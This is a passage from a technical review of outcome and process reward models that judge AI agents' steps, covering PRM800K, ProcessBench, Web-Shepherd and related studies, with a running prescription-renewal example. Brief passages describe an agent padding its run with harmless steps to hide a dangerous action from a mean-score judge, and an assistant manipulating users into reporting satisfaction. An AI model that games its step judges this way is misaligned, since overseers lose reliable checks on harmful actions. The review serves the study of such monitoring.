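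An invented case shows why. A renewal takes two actions, and the agent can start by using a template or by messaging the doctor. If it uses the template, it succeeds 60% of the time whatever it does next. The values come from an older agent that always chose the template. On the rare occasions when someone made it message the doctor, it never read the reply, so messaging has value 0. Reading the reply, which the new agent can do, has value 1.

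| Plan | Sum of values | Sum of advantages | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, then finish | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 60% |
| Message, then read the reply | 0 + 1 = 1.0 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 | 100% |

Adding up the values counts the template's moderate chance of success twice, so the worse plan gets the higher total. When advantages are added instead, the intermediate forecasts cancel, and each total equals the plan's success rate minus the older agent's 60%. This result supports the method of Setlur and colleagues (2024), who reward a step for progress. According to Jia and colleagues, the method uses rollouts to estimate the step's advantage under a chosen policy and takes that estimate as the reward.

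The table also shows that an advantage can mislead when used to judge a single action. Messaging the doctor has an advantage of −0.6, although it begins the better plan. The guarantee applies to the total, so a system that blocked every action with a negative advantage would block the message. AgentPRM avoids the problem of summing values because its agent looks for the highest-valued action at each point. But it would also score the message at 0 until a later round of training included an agent that read the reply.

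Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give a more general condition. For each history $h$, let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{step}}(h)$ be the actions that allow the highest expected total of step rewards from then on, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h)$ the actions that allow the best expected final outcome. An agent that is optimal for the step rewards is certain to be optimal for the outcome if and only if

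$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{step}}(h) \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{out}}(h) \quad \text{at every history } h.$$

The proof is short because the condition nearly restates the goal. Developers have to check that the highest-scoring actions lead to the best outcome, but the step rewards themselves can be numerically wrong. The condition holds, for example, if the error in every action's total is less than half the gap between the best action and the next best.

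Developers can also satisfy the condition exactly with a standard method. They choose any function $\Phi$ of the history, set it to zero at the end of the run, and add $\Phi(h_{t+1}) - \Phi(h_t)$ to each step's reward. The additions cancel over the run, apart from a starting value that is the same for every action, so the agent gets feedback at each step and the best actions stay the same.

Wu and colleagues tested the condition on a task in which an agent is penalized for consulting tools and then guesses a hidden answer. The task is small enough to compute the best policy exactly. Agents rewarded for the final guess came close to that policy, while agents rewarded for the immediate information from each call behaved like planners that look only one step ahead. The researchers then gradually increased the weight of later progress in the reward for earlier actions. Violations of the condition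 disappeared once this weight reached somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95, and the agents' choices shifted accordingly. A small pretrained language model showed the same contrast between the two kinds of reward.

These were small, structured tasks with hand-written step rewards, so they don't show how often a learned judge breaks the condition. A learned judge could break it, for example, by rewarding each completed field on the renewal form but giving nothing for a question to the doctor.

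### What outcome labels reveal about the steps

If training on outcome labels also taught a model to recognise good steps, developers could avoid paying people to judge those steps. Uesato and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They measured how often each system's final answer was wrong. To measure reasoning error, they had people check 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system and counted those with at least one wrong step.

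Each system below generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote on the answer or by using a reward model. The PRM in the table was trained on human labels marking the first serious mistake in a solution.

| How the solver was trained | How it chose a solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
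| On worked solutions by people | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| With an ORM's scores as the reward | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| On worked solutions, then with an ORM's scores as the reward | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| On worked solutions, then with a PRM's scores as the reward | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

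A model trained on final answers got almost as many answers right as one trained on worked solutions, but far more of its correct answers came from bad reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find how many face masks a character uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer.

The ORM did surprisingly well. Rewarding the solver with an ORM's scores, instead of directly for correct answers, cut the reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%. The ORM's predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model learned to check steps because this was easier than working out the answer. The reasoning figures are noisy, however. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if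 it counted when either did. The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% in the last two rows is therefore not meaningful.

They also warn that this may not carry over to other subjects. In mathematics, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so a model can learn a lot about steps from final answers. In other subjects, a bad step can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting satisfaction. In the hospital, ignoring the kidney test usually does no visible harm, so most trajectories with this mistake will have the label "good".

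Jia and colleagues approach the same question through statistics. Suppose the data contain only the total reward of each trajectory, and a program looks for the step rewards whose sums best match the totals. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error in predicting how well a policy $\pi$ will do is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}| / \delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of trajectories and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did. The error grows only polynomially with $H$, so outcome labels are in principle not much worse than step labels. Exponential growth might have seemed likely, because errors at different steps could cancel in the data and then add up under a new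 policy.

The theorem assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among those considered, and that somebody collected the data beforehand. The number $C$ makes the theorem hard to use in safety-critical settings. If the old agent took a dangerous action once in 10,000 opportunities and the new one takes it every time, $C$ is at least 10,000, and the developers need 10,000 times as many trajectories for the same bound. If the old agent never took the action, there is no bound. Jia and colleagues note that when the situation includes everything that came before, as it does for a language model's text, covering all situations becomes as hard as covering all trajectories. A judge that reads the whole history has the same problem.

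Fan and colleagues have since used outcome labels to train a judge that does check steps. In their method, TIPS, a language model reads a trajectory, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as valid or not, and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. Nobody checks the step labels, but training reinforces the whole response, so if examining the steps helps the model predict the outcome, it will learn to examine them more carefully.

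Training on only 3,200 labelled trajectories raised a four-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 when prompted to judge the same solutions, and o1-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.9. A related model gained 13.9 points from the training when it wrote out its reasoning first, but only 0.7 when it gave just labels.

The method works only when outcomes depend tightly on the steps. Let $D$ be the outcome, $Y$ the correct step labels, $Z$ the written reasoning and $R$ what the model can tell before it starts to reason. Fan and colleagues prove that

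$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R).$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning must contain about the steps. The right side contains the initial uncertainty about the outcome, a term for the model's error rate $P_e$, and the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew which steps were correct. Suppose the initial uncertainty is one bit and the model is wrong 10% of the time, which makes the second term 0.47. If knowing which steps were correct would remove all uncertainty about the outcome, the last term is zero, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If 0.6 bits of uncertainty would remain, the bound is negative and no longer requires the reasoning to contain any information about the steps.

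The results on agents fit this account. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a tool-using agent's trajectory, the same four-billion-parameter model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues explain that agents often fail by omitting actions or searching fruitlessly, without any step that is clearly wrong. They also saw a different model get better at predicting outcomes but worse at finding mistakes, apparently because it had learned a shortcut. A developer who tracked only its accuracy at predicting outcomes would have thought it was improving.

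### Rare harm in the prescription example

All of these methods estimate how often attempts succeed, which can be the wrong quantity in a safety-critical setting even if the estimate is perfect. Suppose the hospital counts a renewal as a success if the patient has the drug by the evening and suffers no serious reaction. This standard is looser than requiring a suitable dose, but easier to check. After the abnormal kidney test, renewing at the usual dose succeeds 98% of the time and seriously harms the patient the other 2%. Asking the doctor succeeds 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the doctor answers too late, and the patient waits a day for the drug but is not harmed.

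A perfect outcome score is 0.98 for the usual dose and 0.90 for asking, so the dangerous action wins. As in Christiano's bridge example, every label is correct, but the score treats a late prescription and an injured patient as the same failure. If success counts as 1, a harmless delay as 0 and serious harm as −100, the expected results are

$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times (-100) = -1.02 \quad \text{for the usual dose,}$$

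$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 0 = 0.90 \quad \text{for asking.}$$

The hospital doesn't have to set the penalty at exactly 100, because asking scores higher with any penalty above 4. But someone has to set a penalty and record harm separately from delay.

The penalty doesn't help if the harm never shows up in the data. With eight rollouts of the usual dose, the chance of seeing no harm is $0.98^8$, or 85%. The estimated score is then a perfect 1.00, and asking can't score higher. If one rollout does end in harm, the estimate drops to $(7 - 100)/8$, about −11.6. With eight rollouts, the estimate is never close to the true score of −1.02. It would take 149 rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of harm, and about 30,000 if the harm occurred once in 10,000 renewals. The simulator would also have to reproduce the reaction, because one that ignored how fast the kidneys clear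 the drug would show no harm however many rollouts it ran.

A model trained on the hospital's records could do better, since it can combine many patients with similar test results, but ordinary training does little to reward using those results. Suppose one in ten renewals at the usual dose involves an abnormal kidney test, with the same 2% risk, and all the others succeed. A model that scored every renewal 0.998, whatever the test result, would have an average squared error of 0.001996. A model that used the test perfectly would have an error of 0.001960, which is less than 2% lower, and a developer looking at the overall error could easily miss the difference.

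Including the penalty in the training labels makes harm count for more, but rescaling those labels can leave the values for different actions very close together. AgentPRM, for example, rescales its labels to lie between 0 and 1. With harm at −100, the labels would be 0.980 for the usual dose and 0.999 for asking, so a model that scored the dose 0.01 too high and asking 0.01 too low would reverse their ranking. A separate model that predicts the probability of harm would avoid this, and the hospital could compare that probability directly with the limit it had set. That model would still need examples of patients who came to harm, or a simulator good enough to produce them.

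## Process scores: whether this step is right in itself

A pharmacist who read the record could mark an unsuitable dose as a mistake every time, whatever happened to the patient. Process supervision uses labels like this, made by people who read each step and judge whether it is right. The best-known study of the method, by Lightman and colleagues, used mathematics, where a step is a line or two of a written solution and experts can usually agree on whether it is correct.

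### How people labelled the steps

One fixed version of GPT-4 wrote all the solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, with one step per line. Labellers read each solution from the top and marked every step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct and reasonable, and makes progress towards the solution. A neutral step is also correct and reasonable, and any computation in it is easy to check, but it makes no progress. All other steps are negative. In practice, labellers could also mark an ambiguous step neutral, such as a poor but valid suggestion. The labels therefore combine correctness with progress, although Lightman and colleagues mostly removed the effect of progress by counting neutral steps as positive when they computed scores.

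In the main phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped at the first negative step. This kept labelling costs down and made the comparison with outcome labels cleaner, because an outcome label already shows that a wrong solution contains an error, and the step labels add only the location of the first one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProcessBench* that steps after an error are also hard to label. If a solution finds $x = 2$ when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still use the wrong number.

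Other researchers label the later steps anyway. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) counts any step that rests on an earlier error as incorrect. Suppose the hospital's agent misreads the kidney result and then works out the right dose for the misread figure. Under this rule, the dose calculation is an error. Labellers who stop at the misreading leave the calculation unlabelled, so a judge trained on their labels has been trained on almost no steps that follow a mistake, even though an agent's actions still need to be judged after it makes one.

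A reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, so the researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current best reward model. In each of these, the model must have scored at least one bad step too highly. They collected the labels in ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To take part in the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of a set of test questions, which suggests that people can disagree about steps even in competition mathematics.

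The PRM reads a solution and, at the end of each step, predicts the step's label. If $p_t$ is the probability it gives to step $t$ being correct, the score of a solution with $n$ steps is

$$S = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t.$$

### Step labels against outcome labels

Lightman and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on 500 held-out problems. They had GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked one. The PRM's choice had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. An ORM did slightly better than a majority vote on the answer. The PRM beat both at every number of candidates, and its lead grew as the number increased.

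This comparison wasn't quite fair to either model. The ORM had trained on ten times as many solutions, while the PRM had trained on solutions chosen for being deceptive. The ORM's labels also counted a solution as correct if faulty reasoning happened to reach the right answer. To remove these differences, the researchers trained much smaller reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to label the solutions. One set of small models learned from the large PRM's step labels, up to the first error. Another learned from a single label per solution, which was "correct" only if the large PRM accepted every step. A third learned from labels based on the final answers.

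Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set. The large PRM's whole-solution labels came next, clearly ahead of labels based on final answers. So part of the benefit came from rejecting right answers with bad reasoning, and part from knowing where the error was. This is the best evidence in the paper for process supervision, because only the labels differed. However, the labels came from a model instead of people, and the large PRM scored steps slightly too high. To compensate, the researchers counted a step as wrong whenever the PRM put the chance of an error above 20%.

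Experiments with the small models also tested the practice of labelling deceptive solutions. When 80% of the training solutions were convincing ones with wrong answers, the reward model needed about 2.6 times fewer labels than with solutions picked at random. This saving would help a hospital short of pharmacists, but the method requires a way to identify failed attempts. In mathematics, a program can do this by checking the final answer. If a patient on the wrong dose looks fine, no program can identify that renewal as a failure, so the pharmacist would have to go back to reading ordinary records.

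Lightman and colleagues also tried their reward models on about 230 questions from physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams that were too recent to be in GPT-4's training data. Choosing among 100 solutions to each question, the PRM was right on 72.9%, the ORM on 63.8% and majority voting on 61.3%. In calculus, the ORM scored 68.9%, below majority voting at 80.0%, while the PRM scored 86.7%. What the PRM had learned from MATH evidently carried over to these exams, though the researchers call the difference between the two sets of questions modest.

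### Combining step scores

Multiplying the step scores can produce odd rankings when runs differ in length. If the judge scores every step of a flawless 100-step run at 0.98, the product is about 0.13. A 20-step run with one real mistake scored at 0.3 and the other steps at 0.98 gets about 0.20, so it ranks above the flawless run.

| Way of combining | Flawless run, 100 steps | Flawed run, 20 steps |
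|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The flawed run gets the higher product, even though the formula is sound. Because labelling stops at the first error, each $p_t$ estimates the chance that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones were. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that the whole run is correct, without assuming that the steps are independent. If 0.98 were accurate, the long run would have only a 13% chance of containing no mistake. But a judge may give 0.98 to steps that are right 99.9% of the time. With 0.999 for each step, the long run would score 0.90. An error of 0.019 per step, which is hard to notice in a single score, therefore lowers the run's score from 0.90 to 0.13.

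The minimum ranks these two runs correctly and shows a reviewer which step to look at. But it ignores the number of mistakes, so a run with ten steps at 0.3 scores the same as a run with one. It also penalizes long runs if the judge is noisy. Suppose the judge gives a correct step a very low score 1% of the time, independently at each step. A flawless run of 20 steps then has an 18% chance of at least one such score, and a flawless run of 100 steps has a 63% chance. A system that blocks single actions doesn't need to combine scores, but it would still wrongly stop 63% of flawless 100-step runs at least once.

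The mean is the worst choice where one step can do serious harm, because harmless steps dilute that step's low score. If the 100-step run had one mistake scored at 0.3, its mean would still be 0.973, slightly higher than that of a 20-step run with no mistakes and a score of 0.97 on every step. An agent could hide a dangerous action by adding harmless steps that raise the mean, such as rereading the record a few dozen times.

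In mathematics, the way step scores are combined has mattered little. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps as either positive or negative, and all four results fell between 77.4% and 78.2%. The candidates were all solutions to the same problem by the same model, so their lengths probably didn't differ enough to cause much trouble, but agents' runs can vary far more in length.

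The right way to combine scores also depends on the training labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* against multiplying scores learned from rollouts, because each score already forecasts whether the whole attempt will succeed. If three steps in a row each score 0.6, the forecast is still a 60% chance of success, but the product is 0.22. They recommend using the last score instead. Their measurements support this only weakly. For one model trained on rollout labels, using the last score led to 65.4% correct answers and using the product led to 64.3%, but for the original Math-Shepherd model the product did better by 0.1 points.

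How a solution is divided into steps can change the result. Splitting a step scored at 0.98 into two steps that each score 0.98 lowers the product to 0.96. *CoLD* (2025) reports that PRMs give longer steps higher scores whether or not they are correct, and proposes a correction that holds correctness fixed while the length varies. Zheng and colleagues had to ask a language model to divide all their solutions again, because some models started a new paragraph for every fragment and others put several steps into one paragraph.

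### Finding the first error

Picking a solution with the right answer is only an indirect test of whether a judge can recognise a bad step. Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test this directly. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models, to problems that range from school arithmetic to mathematical Olympiads. If $a_e$ is a judge's accuracy at naming the first wrong step in flawed solutions and $a_c$ its accuracy at recognising correct ones, the score is their harmonic mean,

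$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}.$$

A judge that passes everything has $a_e = 0$ and scores zero. But a middling score can still hide a large gap between accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on flawed ones. On Omni-MATH, the hardest group of problems, a seven-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K scored 44.3. It accepted 86.1% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 29.8% of the flawed ones, and the second figure is the one that matters to anyone using it to prevent harm.

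People with doctoral-level mathematics supplied the correct labels for ProcessBench. They hesitated so much over the difficult problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three experts looked at each solution first, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The first three agreed on 96% of correct solutions to school problems, but on only 48% of flawed solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The researchers threw out about 30% of all solutions, mostly because no three out of five experts agreed. ProcessBench therefore leaves out the most disputed cases, which a judge in actual use would still have to decide.

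Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts also found a faulty step in 3.5% for school arithmetic, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Outcome labels would mark all of these faulty steps as correct, and rollouts would mark many of them as correct.

To measure how much damage this does, Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of PRM on labels from different sources. The table shows each PRM's score on ProcessBench and the share of correct answers when it chose from eight solutions.

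| Source of the step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A prompted language model, same new data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels produced much better error detection than training on rollout labels, with less than a third of the data. It also generalized to harder problems, although PRM800K covers only MATH. On school arithmetic, training on the new rollout labels gave a higher score than training on human labels (74.0 against 68.2), but on Omni-MATH it gave a much lower one (19.8 against 44.3). This fits the experts' finding that solutions with correct answers contain faulty steps more often as problems get harder.

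In the best-of-8 column, the order almost reverses, and a simple majority vote, at 66.2%, beats all four. This test rewards right answers, so a PRM loses points when it correctly marks down a right answer for bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on 259 Omni-MATH solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 1.2% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K did so in 28.2%. Their own best model, with 72 billion parameters, located it in 64.5%.

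Developers who tune a PRM only for best-of-N can end up with a model that behaves like an ORM. Four publicly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues also compared their largest PRM with an ORM of the same size. The two were nearly equal at choosing among eight solutions, at 69.3% and 68.9%, but on ProcessBench the PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore recommends reporting step-level results alongside outcome accuracy. Lightman and colleagues measured only selection, so their main result shows that step labels produce a better selector, not how reliably the PRM finds a faulty step.

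Part of the improvement in the 72-billion-parameter model came from a filter. The researchers labelled every solution both with rollouts and with a prompted language model, and kept the solution only if the two methods agreed on where the error was. In an earlier trial, the filter discarded about 60% of the data, and a PRM trained on the rest did about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels.

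### Step checking in 2026

By the end of 2024, prompted language models had overtaken PRMs on ProcessBench. o1-mini scored 87.9 without special training for the task. Zheng and colleagues attribute this advantage to the models' ability to reason before giving a verdict, whereas the PRMs they tested had to produce a score immediately. Developers have since trained judges that reason first.

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, trained a process reward model without human judges, using labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. A language model writes a proof in ordinary language and pairs each sentence with a formal version of the same step, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. Lean checks the formal steps in order. The first step to fail and all later steps count as incorrect. Another model repairs or discards failures caused only by the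 formal syntax. The procedure produced 152,005 labels on 10,634 proofs.

The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on these labels and used the same method to train another copy on PRM800K. They tested both on *Hard2Verify* (2025), which uses recent Olympiad problems and naturally occurring mistakes by leading models. The score averages accuracy on correct solutions and accuracy on flawed ones. The Lean-trained judge scored 72.8 and the PRM800K-trained judge 63.1. On ProcessBench, the PRM800K-trained judge did better, scoring 83.0 against 74.9. But it did little better than chance at picking a correct proof of an Olympiad-level problem from several attempts. Training on human labels for short solutions does not seem to prepare a judge for long proofs.

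Leading commercial models do better without any training for the task. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 81 and 86 on Hard2Verify and between 80 and 85 on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench scores are no higher than o1-mini's from 2024. The comparison is rough because the instructions differed, but the lack of progress may mean that some of the remaining "errors" come from disputed labels.

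On 200 proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues held out for testing, each of the four models labelled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs. All four got the same 26 proofs wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, all four would be expected to fail on fewer than one of the 200. The models may share weaknesses, in which case a hospital would gain much less than it hoped from asking several of them for a second opinion. The labels may also be wrong. When Claude Opus 5 reviewed samples of the two most common mathematical errors, it judged 13 of the 30 supposedly faulty steps in each sample to be sound. Human reviewers have not yet determined how many of the 26 failures each explanation accounts for.

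Human step labels are also less clearly necessary than they were in 2023. One model that Fan and colleagues trained with only outcome labels scored 77.7 on ProcessBench. This is about five points below the 83.0 from the judge trained on PRM800K, though the two judges started from different models and used different training methods. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from its own experiments, in which a PRM trained on automatically generated labels did very poorly at finding the first error. Whether the judge reasons in writing probably explains much of the disagreement. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) still describes finding the earliest error as difficult for strong PRMs and prompted judges, even in mathematics.

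PRMs typically fail by letting a bad step through. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that they often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong, and traces this partly to training data in which most steps are correct. In PRM800K, for example, 73% of steps are correct, even though its compilers sought out wrong solutions. Training data from a competent hospital agent would be far more skewed toward correct steps.

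### The claimed benefits of process supervision

Lightman and colleagues gave several reasons for preferring process supervision, and their experiments support some much more than others. The best supported is that process supervision shows where an error is. A step label does this by definition, and the small-scale comparison showed that the information helps a reward model learn. This doesn't establish that the trained PRM will find errors in new solutions, and it missed one in an example from the paper. In that problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random one back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. GPT-4 counted five ways for this to happen, one for each colour, and forgot that Bob then has two balls of that colour to choose from. The PRM accepted the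 step, though a busy reader might also have missed the error.

They also argued that process supervision is easier for people to interpret. Step scores show a reviewer where to look first, but a score of 0.3 doesn't identify the error. They didn't test whether people understood the solutions any better. GPT-4 wrote in short, readable steps because the researchers had trained it to do so before they collected any labels. And the experts who labelled ProcessBench could read every line of an Olympiad solution and still be unsure whether it was right. Studies also suggest that a model's written reasoning may leave out things in the prompt that influenced its answer, a difficulty that *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) raises. Every step on the page could then be correct and readers would still not know why the model answered as it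 did.

The most important claim for safety is that process supervision rewards reasoning people endorse, instead of whatever happens to produce good results, which is why Lightman and colleagues called it "inherently safer". The argument is persuasive if the labels are right and the reward model reproduces them. But Lightman and colleagues never used the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they had no evidence about what such training does. Uesato and colleagues had done this kind of training on school arithmetic. It made bad reasoning rarer, but training with an ORM's scores had about the same effect. A PRM that overrates plausible steps would also reward wrong steps that look plausible, which people do not endorse.

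Safer methods often make a system perform worse, but Lightman and colleagues reported that process supervision made theirs perform better in their own comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared a PRM and an ORM at 72 billion parameters and found them about equally good at choosing solutions. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, the ORM was ahead by a tenth of a point. At that size, the PRM's better error-finding did not reduce the number of right answers, but it brought almost no gain either. A developer who measured only right answers would have little reason to choose a PRM over an ORM.

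## What changes when the step is an action in the world

Lightman and colleagues could judge a step in a math solution by reading it, and a wrong step wasted only computing time. When an agent books flights or renews prescriptions, reading an action isn't enough to judge it, and a wrong one does more than waste computing time. Step scoring in mathematics relies on four assumptions, all of which are less likely to hold for agents.

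### Assumptions that come from mathematics

One assumption is that a judge can check a step from its text. If a solution contains the line 13 × 10 = 130, the judge can check the arithmetic from that line alone. But an agent's action is a command, and whether it is right depends partly on what happens when it runs. A button marked "Continue" may open a summary page or charge a credit card, and a judge that scores the click beforehand has to predict which will happen.

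One false step invalidates a proof, so the labellers of PRM800K could stop at the first error. An agent, however, can recover from some mistakes. If it opens the wrong page, it can go back, and if it misspells a file name, it gets an error message and can try again. Sometimes a failed attempt is the quickest way to find out how a system works.

Mathematics also puts everything relevant in front of the judge. On a website or in a hospital, the judge gets only what has reached the agent. If $s$ stands for the true state of the world, the best score it can give is an average over the states that fit the history:

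$$q(h_t, a_t) = \sum_s P(s \mid h_t)\, q(s, a_t).$$

Suppose an agent is about to buy a plane ticket without having opened the page of fare rules, and such fares suit this traveller 80% of the time. A perfect judge would score the purchase 0.8, although this particular ticket either suits the traveller or doesn't. Opening the fare rules would reveal which, so the appropriate action is to open them before buying, even though that completes no part of the task.

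Finally, a model can attempt a mathematics problem many times without consequence. Lightman and colleagues kept one of GPT-4's solutions to each problem and discarded the rest. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) point out in *Web-Shepherd* that an agent can't book a plane ticket eight times and keep the best booking, because the airline won't refund the other seven. The choice has to come before the purchase, among actions the agent has proposed but not carried out.

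They conclude that web agents need PRMs and that ORMs are no use for choosing actions in this setting. The ticket example shows only that the score has to arrive before the action runs. A model trained only on outcomes can provide such a score, as AgentPRM did, but training it takes many finished attempts, which have to be run in an environment where buying a ticket doesn't spend real money.

### Scoring an action before it runs

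Web-Shepherd, the judge that Kim and colleagues built, copes with long tasks by writing a checklist. It reads the user's request and lists a few subgoals, usually between three and five. For each proposed action, it writes some feedback and then decides whether each subgoal is complete, in progress or not complete. The score for $L$ subgoals is

$$r = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[ P_l(\text{yes}) + 0.5\, P_l(\text{in progress}) \right],$$

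where the probabilities come from the model's own predictions for those words. If two of four subgoals are certainly complete, one is certainly under way and the last hasn't begun, the score is 2.5/4, or 0.625. The researchers can sample several pieces of feedback and average the results.

The training data came from people who carried out tasks on real websites. At each step, the researchers labeled the person's action correct and other actions, sampled from language models, incorrect. Some of the sampled actions were probably fine, since there is often more than one way to reach a page, and the researchers used rules to remove the obviously acceptable ones. They didn't carry out the incorrect actions, so the data only includes pages a competent person would reach. If an agent goes off course, the reward model may have to judge actions on pages unlike any of these.

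To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it five possible actions at each step and counted the tasks in which it ranked the person's action first every time. On tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the eight-billion-parameter version of Web-Shepherd did this in 85% of tasks, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. The WebArena percentages are all multiples of five, so the set probably contains only about 20 tasks. On the larger Mind2Web set, Web-Shepherd scored between 51% and 61%. Longer tasks are also harder to pass, because the judge must be right at every step. A judge with an independent 95% chance of being right at each step would pass only 36% of twenty-step tasks, and twenty steps was typical of the hard tasks in the training data.

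Web-Shepherd also raised the share of 165 WebArena tasks that a GPT-4o-mini agent completed, from 23.6% when the agent worked alone to 34.5% when Web-Shepherd chose among five proposals at every step. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own proposals without a checklist, the rate fell to 15.8%, lower than with no judge. With a checklist, it was 24.2%.

Most of Web-Shepherd's mistakes follow from the broken assumptions. It misjudged the effects of actions, for example giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information. It misread pages because it didn't account for the effects of earlier actions. It also invented checklist items, such as applying a filter on a site that had no filters. *WebArbiter* (2026), which proposes a rival judge, argues that checklists fail when a page's layout or wording changes, and that judges using them often pass actions that are only superficially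 correct.

A more basic problem for safety is that the checklist measures how much of the task is done. Pressing "buy" completes the last subgoal, so it would probably get a high score whether or not the ticket is refundable. Someone could add "confirm that the fare is refundable" to the list, but only if they thought of it in advance.

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the checklist and marks the target of the proposed action on the current screenshot. Its agents control a web browser by clicking at positions on the screen, and a judge can learn little from a pair of coordinates. The judge, a prompted model that can read images, also receives the request and a list of earlier actions. It reasons in writing about whether the action targets something that is on the page, avoids repeating earlier work and helps with the task, and then gives a score of 1 or 0. It never sees the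 next page, because the click isn't carried out.

The researchers used these verdicts to train agents. The usual alternative is a rule that rewards an action only if it matches the one taken in a successful run, which penalizes other valid actions and can't be applied to failed runs. On the same training situations from successful runs, training with the rule raised a four-billion-parameter agent's success rate on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, from 27.5% to 34.7%, while training with two different judges raised it to 36.6% and 36.8%. With a judge, training could also include situations from failed runs, which brought the rate to 42.4%. On another set of live tasks, the rule did slightly better, at 29.9% against 28.8%. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify tasks as successes or failures, so its errors also affect these figures.

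Agents trained with the two judges performed almost equally well, even though GPT-5-mini passed about half of the actions it graded and the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B passed more than 70%. According to He and colleagues, training compares each action with others proposed in the same situation, so a judge's general strictness cancels out. Individual mistakes also matter less because training averages over thousands of verdicts. Neither effect helps when a single verdict decides whether to block an action. A judge that blocked half of all actions would make the agent nearly unusable, and the training results can't show which of the two judges had the better standard.

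### Judges that can look at the result

A judge has an easier job if it can see what the action did. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge screenshots from before and after the action, with a summary of earlier actions. On computer tasks, the judge labelled 86.0% of steps correctly, and 91.3% after being trained alongside the agent. Its step scores correctly predicted whether the whole attempt would succeed only 55.2% of the time before training and 60.4% after. Seeing the next page evidently helps a judge tell whether a click worked, but doesn't help it much in predicting how the task will end. Seeing the result isn't always enough to judge a step, either. In a text game, a different model that had a summary of earlier actions and their consequences labelled only 47.0% of steps correctly, and 56.4% after training.

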